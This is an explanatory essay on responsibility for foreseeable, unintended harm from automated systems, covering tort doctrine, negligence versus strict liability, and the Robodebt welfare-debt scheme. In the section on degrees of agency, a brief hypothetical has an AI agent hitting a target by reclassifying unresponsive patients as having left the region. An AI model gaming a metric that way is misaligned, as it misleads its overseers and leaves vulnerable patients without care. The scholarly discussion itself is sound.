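# Responsibility for foreseeable harm from systems that have no intentions

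## What it means to be responsible for harm that nobody intended

Moral philosophy and tort law, the branch of civil law under which injured people claim compensation, both deal with responsibility for unintended harm. People often judge blame by what someone intended, which works poorly for automated systems. A benefits formula, a ranking algorithm or a chatbot can injure people in ways that its makers could have predicted, even though nobody who built or ran it wanted the injuries and the system itself may have no intentions.

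Suppose a regional health service buys a program to renew repeat prescriptions. The program texts each patient when a medicine is about to run out, and the patient has two days to confirm. If the patient doesn't reply, the renewal lapses. In a trial with 50,000 patients, 49,000 got their medicines sooner than before. About 1,000 did not reply in time, and some of them ended up in hospital. Most of the 1,000 had dementia, severe depression or no working phone. A manager reads the trial report and extends the program to the whole region, where the same thing happens on a larger scale.

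The manager is the obvious candidate for blame, since she knew the figures and went ahead. The duty to prevent the harm lay more widely, with the health service as deployer (the party that puts a system to use on people), probably with the software firm as developer (the party that builds it), and with any safety officer whose job was to review the trial. As for who should pay, the manager could not cover the cost of so many injuries, but the health service or its insurer could, and either might owe compensation without deserving any blame.

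### Four kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" in different senses and often misunderstand each other as a result. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it by getting drunk every night.

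*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's classification to automated systems and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility requires the least. An actor has it if their contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. A clerk who uploads the patient list every evening and the manager both meet this test, but that doesn't establish that either is at fault.

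Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. It includes any duty of care, which is a legal or moral requirement to take reasonable steps to avoid harming particular people. Porter and colleagues think it unfair to impose such a duty unless it is clear, feasible and suited to the context, and does not conflict with the holder's other duties. An instruction to the clerk to "watch for problems" in 50,000 records would be neither clear nor feasible.

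Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. Moral responsibility has two layers in Porter and colleagues' account. In the first, an outcome is attributable to people who helped to cause it, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it, and those people owe an explanation. This layer is close to answerability, which means owing others both an explanation and a response for an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. The second layer is blame, which also requires that they fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect.

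In the prescription case, someone can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. If nobody showed the clerk the trial results, he is causally responsible but not to blame. The safety officer had role responsibility, but if she urged the manager in writing to have staff telephone everyone who failed to reply, and the manager overruled her, she did her duty even though the harm still happened. The health service may be legally responsible although its board never saw the report, because under vicarious liability an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. An engineer at the software firm who saw the results and kept quiet may deserve blame even if no court would hold him liable.

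The program itself has only a task. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems are neither moral agents nor legal persons, and they warn that talk of transferring moral responsibility to a machine lets people avoid their own.

Everyone in the story might still have an excuse. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that a model of individual liability lets people excuse themselves when many of them together produce an injustice. They can plead that they did not know enough, that they worked for someone else, or that they had no power to change the result. Some of these pleas will be true. Buddeberg responds by treating responsibility primarily as a practice of justifying oneself to the people affected, and only secondarily as liability. On this view,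 the manager and the software firm owe the patients a justification even if neither owes them money. This suits unintended harm well, though it leaves open what the patients may do if the reasons they are given are poor.

### Intending harm and foreseeing it

The manager did not want anyone to miss a dose, but she expected that some patients would. The doctrine of double effect is the classic argument that the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, although causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the usual illustration, defenders of the doctrine condemn a terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, but permit a tactical bomber to attack a military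 target knowing that just as many civilians will die.

A traditional version of double effect sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself; the agent must intend only the good effect; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and the reason for allowing the bad effect must be proportionately grave. People who invoke the doctrine as an excuse tend to forget the last condition. A doctor might defend a dose of morphine that eases a dying patient's pain and, as the textbook case assumes, hastens death, but could not defend a lethal dose for kidney stones on the ground that the death was only a side effect. The philosopher Michael Walzer added in 1977 that people who foresee such harm must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. Double effect therefore gives the manager little help, because telephoning the patients who had not replied would have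 spared many of them at some cost to the service.

The line between means and side effect is also less firm than it looks in the bomber cases. A different manager might keep the two-day deadline because lapsed prescriptions save money on drugs. The lapses would then be her means, but it is less clear whether the hospital admissions would be too. She could truthfully say that she wanted only unclaimed prescriptions and would have been delighted if everyone had stayed well. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not settled it. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether an agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves her purpose through their involvement, even if the harm itself is of no use to her. He thought such harm needs a stronger justification than harm to bystanders. His test puts the cost-cutting manager in the worse category but not the original one,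 which seems right.

Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more inclined to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it, so a widespread belief that a company "meant" to hurt its users is weak evidence that it did.

In American tort law, a court can treat a consequence as intended even if the defendant never desired it. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of a law school casebook, explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result.

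The standard example is Garratt v. Dailey, a 1955 decision of Washington's Supreme Court that appears in full in Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts*. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair, and Ruth Garratt fell and broke her hip when she tried to sit where it had been. The trial judge found that the boy meant no harm and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a finding on what he knew. If he was substantially certain that she would try to sit there, he had committed battery, the tort of intentional harmful contact, whatever his motive. Awareness of a very grave risk would not be enough for battery, though it might amount to negligence or to recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk.

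Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, quotes the Restatement's commentary, which confines this rule to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. Simons calls the limit a good start, though not perfect. Without some such limit, the rule would seem to cover the health service, whose managers are all but certain that the program will leave some patients without medicine but don't know which ones. Every car maker would also be liable for battery, since some drivers are sure to be hurt.

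Courts do not always keep the class of potential victims small. In 2016 a federal court in Alabama considered a claim against 3M and other companies for discharging the industrial chemicals PFOA and PFOS into the Tennessee River, thirteen miles upstream of a drinking-water intake. The extract in CALI's casebook shows that the judge let a battery claim proceed because the companies allegedly knew that the chemicals remained in the treated water, and could be substantially certain that people would drink it. The proposed class included the customers of several water utilities. The result may differ from the car maker's because practically everyone who drank the water came into contact with the chemicals, whereas a car maker knows only that an unlucky few will crash. The ruling also came early in the case and decided only that the claim could go forward.

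Software makes the distinction harder to apply in another way. On the day of the launch, the health service knows a rate, about one patient in fifty. Two days after each batch of texts, the program has a list of everyone who has not replied, and a member of staff who opens the list knows their names. The decision in Garratt v. Dailey depended on what the boy actually knew, so a deployer that never opens the list would probably fall outside the rule. Unfortunately, this gives the deployer a reason not to open it.

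Statistical knowledge still matters elsewhere in the law. Simons cites a comment in the Restatement on products liability, according to which manufacturers deliberate to some extent about injuries, because they choose how much to spend on quality control knowing that a predictable number of flawed goods will reach buyers. The comment gives this as a reason for making them pay without proof of fault.

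Claims for unintended harm mostly rest on negligence or strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was, though the injured person must still connect the harm to the defendant's activity or product. Geistfeld (2026) reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars expect negligence to be ordinarily infeasible to prove when AI systems are opaque, and under mainstream theory, that difficulty is a reason for strict liability.

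### Three degrees of agency

So far the prescription program has been a non-agentic system, which applies a fixed rule or mechanism and has no goals. Two days later, the renewal lapses.

A weakly agentic system adjusts its output towards a target or a user but makes no long plans. The health service would have one if it replaced the standard text with a program that learns which wording and time of day bring the most replies per message. Such a program might stop texting patients who never answer, because those messages don't raise its score.

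An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means. An AI agent might be given access to the records and told to get lapsed prescriptions below one percent. It could lower the figure by arranging for someone to telephone the patients' relatives, or by reclassifying patients who haven't responded as having left the region.

Writers on AI agents define them differently. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines them as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), emphasizes that agents now act on outside systems without a human approving each act at the time. An agent's choice of means matters more for blame, because it weakens people's control and foresight, and attributing an outcome to someone depends on both. Some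 philosophers conclude that this opens a responsibility gap, a situation in which blame seems appropriate but no one meets the conditions for it.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether to describe such systems as having intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think that current AI agents have none in the human sense, and worry that laws requiring intention might therefore shield the use of AI from liability. They prefer objective standards of conduct, and they call the people who design, deploy and use the programs "the real parties in interest". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. The dispute is narrower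 than it sounds, because both pairs of scholars would hold people and companies liable, and neither wants to make AI systems legal persons.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable person is more likely than most to be harmed by a system, or less able to avoid, contest or recover from the harm. Some people are more susceptible to harm. A week without hay fever tablets is a nuisance, but a few missed doses can bring on a seizure in someone with epilepsy. Others depend on the system. Patients who can get a medicine only through the health service cannot go elsewhere for a better reminder system. Still others cannot contest a decision or leave. A man with dementia who does not know that a text arrived cannot complain that his prescription lapsed.

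Under tort law's old "thin skull" rule, defendants are liable for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually susceptible to it. CALI's casebook gives the example of Smith v. Leech Brain, an English case from 1962. Molten metal burned a worker's lip because his employer had not provided adequate safeguards, cancer developed at the site of the burn, and he died. The employer had to pay for the death, though nobody would have expected such a burn to cause it. The rule only determines how much a defendant owes once the claimant has established a tort.

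Known vulnerability matters earlier, in deciding what reasonable care requires. The manager had a trial report that listed dementia among the reasons patients did not respond, so she could hardly argue that it was reasonable to plan only for patients who answer their phones. Buddeberg allows other people to demand reasons on behalf of those who cannot complain.

### The nine cases

The nine cases that follow all involve harm that no person set out to cause. The drifting barge and the burst reservoir come first because they show negligence and strict liability in disputes with no computer in them. After that, the order runs roughly from less agency to more: a fixed formula that raised false welfare debts, social media feeds, a self-driving test car with a person at the wheel, chatbots, and an AI agent that entered a government health portal. Two thought experiments interrupt this order after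 the car. The first, about an autonomous weapon, tests whether there can be harm for which nobody is to blame. The second, about a lorry driver, tests whether a person can owe something without being at fault. The European Union's Product Liability Directive comes between the chatbots and the agent because it is a legislature's answer to the question of who should pay.

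## A drifting barge and a burst reservoir: negligence and strict liability compared

The best-known test for negligence in American law comes from a dispute over a barge, the Anna C, which sank in New York Harbor on January 4, 1944. Judge Learned Hand described the facts in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal decision from the Second Circuit. The barge lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five more barges tied to her in a row. A tug called the Carroll came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and its crew had to remove a line that was in the way. First, the tug's deckhand and a harbormaster who worked for the tug's charterer checked the Anna C's ropes and adjusted them badly. All six barges broke loose. The Anna C drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but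 nobody was on board to notice that she was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon, was still away twenty-one hours later, and made up a story to explain his absence.

The men who adjusted the ropes were clearly at fault. Hand found it harder to decide whether the barge's owner, Conners Marine, had been careless too, which would reduce what it could recover for its own barge. He went through thirteen earlier decisions and found no general rule. In one, a bargee was at fault for going ashore for breakfast, while in another the court found no fault although the bargee was away from nine until half past one. Hand explained the variation by saying that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions.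 An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

P times L is the expected loss, the average cost of the danger if the same situation came up many times. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a man aboard costs $10 a day and removes a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a $30,000 sinking. The expected loss is $30 a day, so anyone who had to bear both costs would pay the $10. An owner who leaves the barge unattended saves $10 a day by exposing other people to an expected loss three times as large.

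Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it. If a precaution lowers the probability of an accident from P₀ to P₁, its burden B should be compared with (P₀ − P₁)L, the reduction in expected loss. Spending on care can also vary in small steps. If x is the amount spent and p(x) is the remaining probability of an accident, the total cost is x + p(x)L. This total is lowest where one more dollar of care would save exactly one dollar of expected loss, and someone who spends that amount is not negligent.

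Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no figures into it. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or a harbor is crowded, but that the barge must not become the bargee's prison. In wartime, on a short January day, crews were constantly shifting barges in a hurry. The owner could expect that somebody would do the work badly, and had to guard against that carelessness. The court held that Conners should have had a man aboard during the working hours of daylight, and it left open whether he had to be there at night.

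The court divided the damages according to what a bargee on board could have prevented. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from drifting, because the two men adjusting the ropes would have ignored him, so Conners recovered the full cost of the collision. But a bargee could have prevented the sinking by calling for help, so Conners, the tug's owner and the tug's charterer each had to bear a third of that loss.

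### The reservoir and the tiger

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords dealt with defendants who had not been careless. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. The site lay over five old mine shafts filled with soil. The builders seem to have noticed the shafts but did not take reasonable care over them, and the mill owners knew nothing of the danger. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts, ran along disused tunnels and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby.

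*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) explains why an ordinary negligence claim would have failed. The builders were independent contractors, so the mill owners were not liable for their mistakes as an employer would be for those of its staff. The mine operator could win only if the mill owners were liable without fault. The first court rejected his claim, but an appeal court reversed that decision and the House of Lords upheld the reversal.

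Mr Justice Blackburn had stated the rule in the appeal court. Someone who for his own purposes brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", though he might be excused if the escape was the victim's own fault or an act of God. Lord Cairns added that the mill owners had put their land to a "non-natural use", and Lord Cranworth said that someone who brings such a thing onto his land is responsible "however careful he may have been". Both lords relied on a contrast between two earlier mining cases. In one, a mine owner dug out all his coal, after which water seeped down by itself into his neighbor's mine, and he owed nothing. In the other, a mine owner pumped up extra water that reached the neighboring mine, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent.

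The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* is narrower today. According to a digest of the case, the House of Lords declined to apply it in 2003 when a large water pipe broke near a gas main.

Blackburn meant his rule to cover "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches", and keepers had long been liable for their beasts. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the damage it does, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog or another domestic animal is normally liable without fault only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous. George Fletcher mentions cases in which courts refused to impose strict liability for a vicious dog because the owner neither knew nor had reason to know that it was vicious.

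Animals are an instructive precedent for automated systems because they have something like a will. Water escapes wherever the ground is weakest, whereas a tiger finds its own way out and picks its own victim, though nobody can sensibly call it guilty. Blackburn put beasts and water under one rule, although judges might have reasoned that the tiger's choice came between the keeper and the injury and so relieved the keeper of responsibility. Under that rule, the keeper is liable because he knew what kind of thing he had and kept it anyway.

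Courts in the dog cases also deal sensibly with ignorance. An owner who sees the postman limping and avoids asking why still has reason to know that his dog bites. The same could be said of a deployer that never opens its list of patients who failed to reply. Avoidable ignorance was a large part of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false welfare debts.

### Two thousand patients

Suppose a company runs an automated service that sets insulin doses for 2,000 frail people who live alone. Each patient has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious overdose in any year, and each overdose does $500,000 in harm. The company can expect 20 overdoses a year, causing $10 million in harm, although it doesn't know which patients will suffer them.

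For $4 million a year, the company could have nurses telephone any patient whose readings look odd. The calls would prevent 12 overdoses a year, or $6 million of harm, so the company is negligent if it doesn't make them. For another $5 million a year, nurses could also visit patients at home. The visits would prevent only four more overdoses, or $2 million of harm, so the company is not negligent if it leaves them out. With calls but no visits, eight patients a year still suffer an overdose, for a total of $4 million of harm.

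The company's costs under each rule, in millions of dollars a year, are as follows.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total cost to everyone | Company pays under negligence | Company pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Calls | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Calls and visits | 9 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

The $6 million in the top row follows Carroll Towing, where Conners bore the cost of only the damage that its bargee could have prevented. In practice it would be hard to tell which 12 of the 20 patients the calls would have saved, so a court might make the company compensate all 20, but making the calls is cheaper in either case.

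Under both rules the company does best by paying for the calls and leaving out the visits, so strict liability makes it no more careful than negligence does. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $4 million. Under negligence, eight patients lose $500,000 each and have no claim, because the company took every precaution a court would require. Under strict liability the company pays them, and it can recover the money by charging each of its 2,000 patients $2,000 a year more, if they can afford it.

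### Whether to offer the service at all

The two rules can also lead a company to different decisions about how much business to do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do an activity from how much of it they do. In his example, even careful motorists sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful motorist pays nothing for these accidents, so he has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for every pedestrian he hit, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the harm he could expect to cause.

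Shavell puts the argument in a short model. Let x be the injurer's level of care and y the level of activity. Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of care, and let l(x) be the expected harm per unit of activity. The net benefit to society is then

a(x, y) − y·l(x).

Under strict liability the injurer pays y·l(x) in compensation, so his net benefit equals the overall net benefit, and whatever is best for him is best overall. Under negligence he takes the care that the courts require, x̄, and owes nothing. His net benefit is then a(x̄, y), which doesn't include the harm, so he increases the activity until a little more would bring him no further benefit.

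Suppose the insulin company makes $3 million a year from its frail patients after paying for the calls. Suppose also that this profit is the whole value of the service, because the patients don't realize it is dangerous and pay as much as they think it is worth. Under negligence, the company keeps its $3 million and continues the service, while eight patients suffer $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year and stop serving these patients, which is better because the service does more harm than good.

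The result depends heavily on what the patients know. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning treat it as part of the price of a meal, so they eat out the right amount even if a careful restaurant owes them nothing. Likewise, patients who understood the remaining danger would count it as a cost of $2,000 a year and pay that much less for the service. The company's income would fall by $4 million, and it would stop offering the service under negligence too. Strict liability changes the outcome when customers underestimate the danger or when the victims are not customers. Both are common with vulnerable people, since a frail patient is unlikely to know the failure rate of a dosing program, and someone who depends on a welfare office cannot choose another.

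Diners who can count on full compensation do not need to know the risk, but Shavell notes that no payment compensates a person for dying. People who underestimate a fatal risk will therefore accept too much of it under either rule.

A court could count the level of activity as part of reasonable care. Shavell thinks courts avoid doing so because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. A court that had the figures for the insulin service might hold that enrolling frail patients was itself careless, but courts seldom have such figures. The same difficulty affects anything else that judges leave out of the standard of care, such as how much a company spends on safety research.

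When victims can also reduce accidents, neither rule is perfect. To give both a driver and a pedestrian the right incentive to limit their trips, a rule would have to make each bear the whole loss, which is impossible. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better where restraining injurers matters more than restraining victims. He suggests that this helps to explain the rule about wild animals, since keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous while the neighbors are only leading normal lives. The patients in the example are much like the neighbors, because they cannot reasonably do without insulin.

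Courts have generally reserved strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first requirement but regards the second as a logical error with perverse consequences. The second requirement matters for software because software can spread quickly. If the insulin service grew from 2,000 patients to two million, it would be much more common and, at the same rate of injury, would injure a thousand times as many people. The European Union's Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault for defective software, however common the software is.

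Shavell acknowledges that his 1980 model assumes lawsuits cost nothing and nobody minds risk as such, and that it ignores how wealth is distributed. He also concedes that it cannot explain why negligence remains the dominant rule in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, since strict liability does at least as well in about half of his comparisons. Perhaps negligence dominates because strict liability would produce too many expensive disputes.

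### Whether it is fair to make a careful company pay

Strict liability might be unfair to companies even if it gave them better incentives, but George Fletcher thinks victims are more often the ones treated unfairly. He objects to what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, which leaves victims to bear their own losses whenever a risk's benefits to the community exceed its costs. For example, a streetcar company may know that its cars occasionally jump the tracks and that better rails would mean much higher fares. If the rails are not worth the money, the people the cars hit get nothing. Fletcher asks why the passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims.

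Fletcher's alternative is the paradigm of reciprocity. Under it, everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security, so people can claim compensation for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they impose on others. Pilots flying near each other impose similar risks, so one who suffers a collision must prove negligence. A homeowner poses no danger to an aircraft overhead and can recover for a crash without proving negligence. Most households have pets, children or friends who pose a slight danger to the neighbors, and these risks cancel out, but a household that keeps a tiger imposes a much greater risk than its neighbors do and is liable for the harm even without negligence. Fletcher explains Rylands in the same way. The reservoir was an unfamiliar danger in a coal-mining district, and he would have expected a different result in textile country,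 where every mill had its own reservoir.

On this view the insulin company should pay. Its service can cause fatal overdoses in patients, who pose no comparable danger to the company. The service's usefulness would be a reason not to ban it, but the company could still owe compensation, which Fletcher describes as "taxing, but not prohibiting" useful activities.

Fletcher allows excuses even under strict liability, including unavoidable ignorance. In a Utah case, a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated such a reaction. Fletcher treats this as an excuse, though the court called it something else. The insulin company could not use this excuse because it knows its overdose rate. One objection to such excuses is that excusing the injurer out of sympathy leaves the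 victim to bear the loss while the injurer pays nothing.

Reciprocity is hard to apply, and Fletcher admits that he has no precise way to decide which risks are of the same kind. The risk from a dog presumably offsets the risk from a neighbor's cat, but it is less clear that the risk from a bicycle offsets the risk from a car. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the principle. He argues that two other considerations override reciprocity when they conflict with it: who could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed. For the insulin service, all three considerations favor holding the company liable, although the patients share in the benefits. They could conflict if a charity ran the service at a loss.

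In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) connects liability without fault to a broader view of action. He holds that people are responsible for the outcomes of what they do even when they are not to blame. Someone who accidentally trips a stranger, for example, should apologize and help them up. To act is to take a chance, because nobody controls everything that follows, and people who take credit when their luck is good cannot disclaim responsibility when it is bad. Honoré calls this "taking the rough with the smooth". Anyone who controls a situation and stands to gain from it is entitled to the gains but must also bear the losses. He applies the idea to businesses and states as well as to individuals.

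Honoré's view does not by itself make anyone liable to pay. He accepts that a blameless person may owe only an apology, as perhaps when a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The case for payment is stronger when a company takes known risks with other people's health year after year and keeps the profits. Writing about past greenhouse gas emissions in *Outcome Responsibility*, Zellentin (2018) notes that the usual argument for making blameless people pay appeals to social practices, such as strict liability, that are supposed to be beneficial. She points out that this argument needs more work when the people harmed were never involved in the practice. The difficulty seems smaller for an insulin patient, who is at least a customer of the company.

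Supporters of corrective justice, the theory that private law exists to undo injustices between two parties, have a more basic objection. In Ernest Weinrib's version, liability joins the defendant and the plaintiff as the "doer and sufferer of the same injustice". If the insulin company made the calls and took every other reasonable precaution, it is hard to see what injustice it did. Making it pay would then take money from one innocent party and give it to another. If the aim is only to spread the patients' losses, a public insurance fund could do that without singling out the company.

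Alan Brudner raises a related objection about freedom, arguing that almost any act might injure somebody, so a duty never to injure would oblige people to devote themselves entirely to the welfare of others. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, replies that this misdescribes strict liability, which imposes a duty to succeed, whereas negligence law imposes a duty to try. A drunk driver who misses a pedestrian by luck has fulfilled a duty not to injure him without taking any care. Someone who wraps a friend in cotton wool to keep him safe has broken that duty if the friend turns out to be allergic to the cotton. Extreme care is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to fulfil the duty, and it can even be self-defeating, as with overcautious drivers, so the duty gives nobody a reason to take unlimited care.

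Gardner's reply refutes Brudner's argument and gives Weinrib a wrong he could cite, the failure to avoid injuring the patient. It is less clear that Weinrib should accept this reply, since he could say that nobody should have a duty whose performance depends so much on luck.

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, uses luck as an argument for strict liability. He borrows a story from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers who glance at the same shoe-shop window. One drives on, and the other hits a motorcyclist and faces a $5 million claim that bankrupts him. Under negligence law their outcomes differ enormously, although they were equally careless. Keating argues that most modern accidents come from organized activities that will inevitably injure some people, and that it is fairer to charge the cost to the activity than to leave it with whichever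 individuals happen to be involved. A business can treat accidents as an operating cost, whereas a single injury can ruin a victim's life. This argument fits the insulin company much better than it fits a private motorist.

In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a later reply to critics, Keating (2025) describes strict liability as a response to a "conditional wrong" and denies that it is merely a price for doing harm. On this view, the company may run the service if it compensates the people it injures, but it wrongs the eight patients if it keeps the profits and leaves them to bear the cost. This is the most convincing answer to Weinrib, because it identifies something that this company does to these patients. It also explains why a public fund would be an incomplete substitute, since the company would still profit from injuries that other people had paid for.

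### Problems with the calculation

The obvious figure to use for L in the Hand formula is the damages that a court would award. Damages for injury normally include lost earnings, so they tend to be lower for people who are retired, unemployed or poorly paid. If each frail patient would receive $200,000 instead of $500,000, the calls would prevent only $2.4 million of harm at a cost of $4 million, and the company could skip the calls without being negligent. Frail people would then get less protection because they earn less. The thin-skull rule partly offsets this, because it makes the company pay for complications that a healthier person would not have had.

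Strict liability does not solve this problem. If each award were $200,000, the company would save money by making no calls, because it would pay $4 million a year for 20 overdoses instead of $5.6 million for the calls and the eight overdoses that remained.

Hand wrote about the gravity of the injury and did not equate it with the size of an award. A court could therefore value everyone's health equally when it decides what care to require, and find the company negligent for omitting the calls. But if damages stayed at $200,000 per patient, the company might still prefer to pay $2.4 million for the 12 avoidable overdoses than make the calls. To change the company's decision, a court would have to award more than the patients' measured losses, or a regulator would have to require the calls directly.

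Some harms are hard to price. An overdose may leave a patient afraid to sleep alone, and that fear has no market value. Keating argues that people's aims are too different to measure on one scale, so a benefit to some people does not simply cancel a danger to others. A mountaineer may rationally risk his own life for the summit, but it does not follow that he may risk someone else's. George Fletcher adds that the formula looks more precise than it is. Anyone who uses it must first decide which consequences count, and cannot include unforeseeable ones.

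These objections are a reason to be wary of close calculations, but not to ignore the figures altogether. If calls costing $4 million would prevent 12 serious overdoses, the company needs a very good explanation for not making them. Strict liability has the advantage that a court need not estimate probabilities, because the injuries have already happened, though it must still put a monetary value on them.

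Both rules also depend on the defendant being able to pay. Suppose the company has only $6 million and no other income. Under strict liability, it could spend $4 million on calls and lose its last $2 million to the eight injured patients, or make no calls and lose all $6 million to the twenty. It ends up with nothing either way, so it has no financial reason to make the calls. Under negligence, it keeps $2 million if it makes them. A defendant with little money may therefore be more careful under negligence than under strict liability, though the eight patients get nothing under negligence and only half of their losses under strict liability. Requiring the company to buy insurance before it enrolls anyone would help with both problems, particularly if the insurer charged less to companies that made the calls.

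Finally, strict liability can drive out services that people need. The earlier figures assumed that the company's $3 million profit was the whole value of the service. If patients would have been willing to pay another $2 million, the service is worth $5 million and does $4 million of harm, so it ought to continue. Under strict liability, the company would still lose $1 million a year. It could make up the loss by charging each patient $500 more, which is less than the extra benefit they get on average, but some may not have $500. It might also drop frail patients, who cost more to insure. A public health service that charges nothing would need a larger budget to compensate injured patients without cutting care.

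## Robodebt: a fixed formula that raised false debts against welfare recipients

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), who approved a Federal Court settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Nobody seems to have wanted to invent debts. The system that produced them was non-agentic, since it only divided one number and compared the result with another.

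### How averaging produced a false debt

Under Australian law, a welfare recipient's entitlement depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had recipients' reported earnings for each fortnight. The tax office had totals from employers, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered, and where the average was higher than the reported income, it treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

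Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefit. Suppose also (the rates are invented) that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is A$5,850, and the department's 10 percent penalty raises the debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

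The same calculation works for anyone. Let yₜ be a person's earnings in fortnight t, let ȳ be their average over the year, and let b(y) be the benefit due at income y. If they reported honestly, the false debt is the sum of

b(yₜ) − b(ȳ)

over the fortnights they spent on benefit. Every term is zero if their earnings never vary. Since b falls as income rises, a fortnight usually adds to the debt when the person earned less than their average, and those are the fortnights in which people tend to claim. The errors therefore had no reason to cancel out, and they were worst for people who moved in and out of work.

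Anyone who understood the method could have predicted this, and the department had also checked. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand in 2014, and just over 95 percent of them differed. So before the launch, the department had statistical knowledge that it would send out a great many wrong debts, though it could not say who would receive them.

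### Leaving recipients to disprove the debt

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year before Robodebt. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They averaged income only occasionally, often because the recipient agreed that the result was right. Under Robodebt, the department applied the average automatically unless the recipient supplied better information.

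The scheme reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department sent letters to old addresses and left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. If recipients didn't respond, the department averaged their income.

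Responding did not always prevent a false debt. The woman in the example might log on, see her correct annual income of A$26,000 and confirm it, without being warned that the system would then average the figure and raise a debt. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging.

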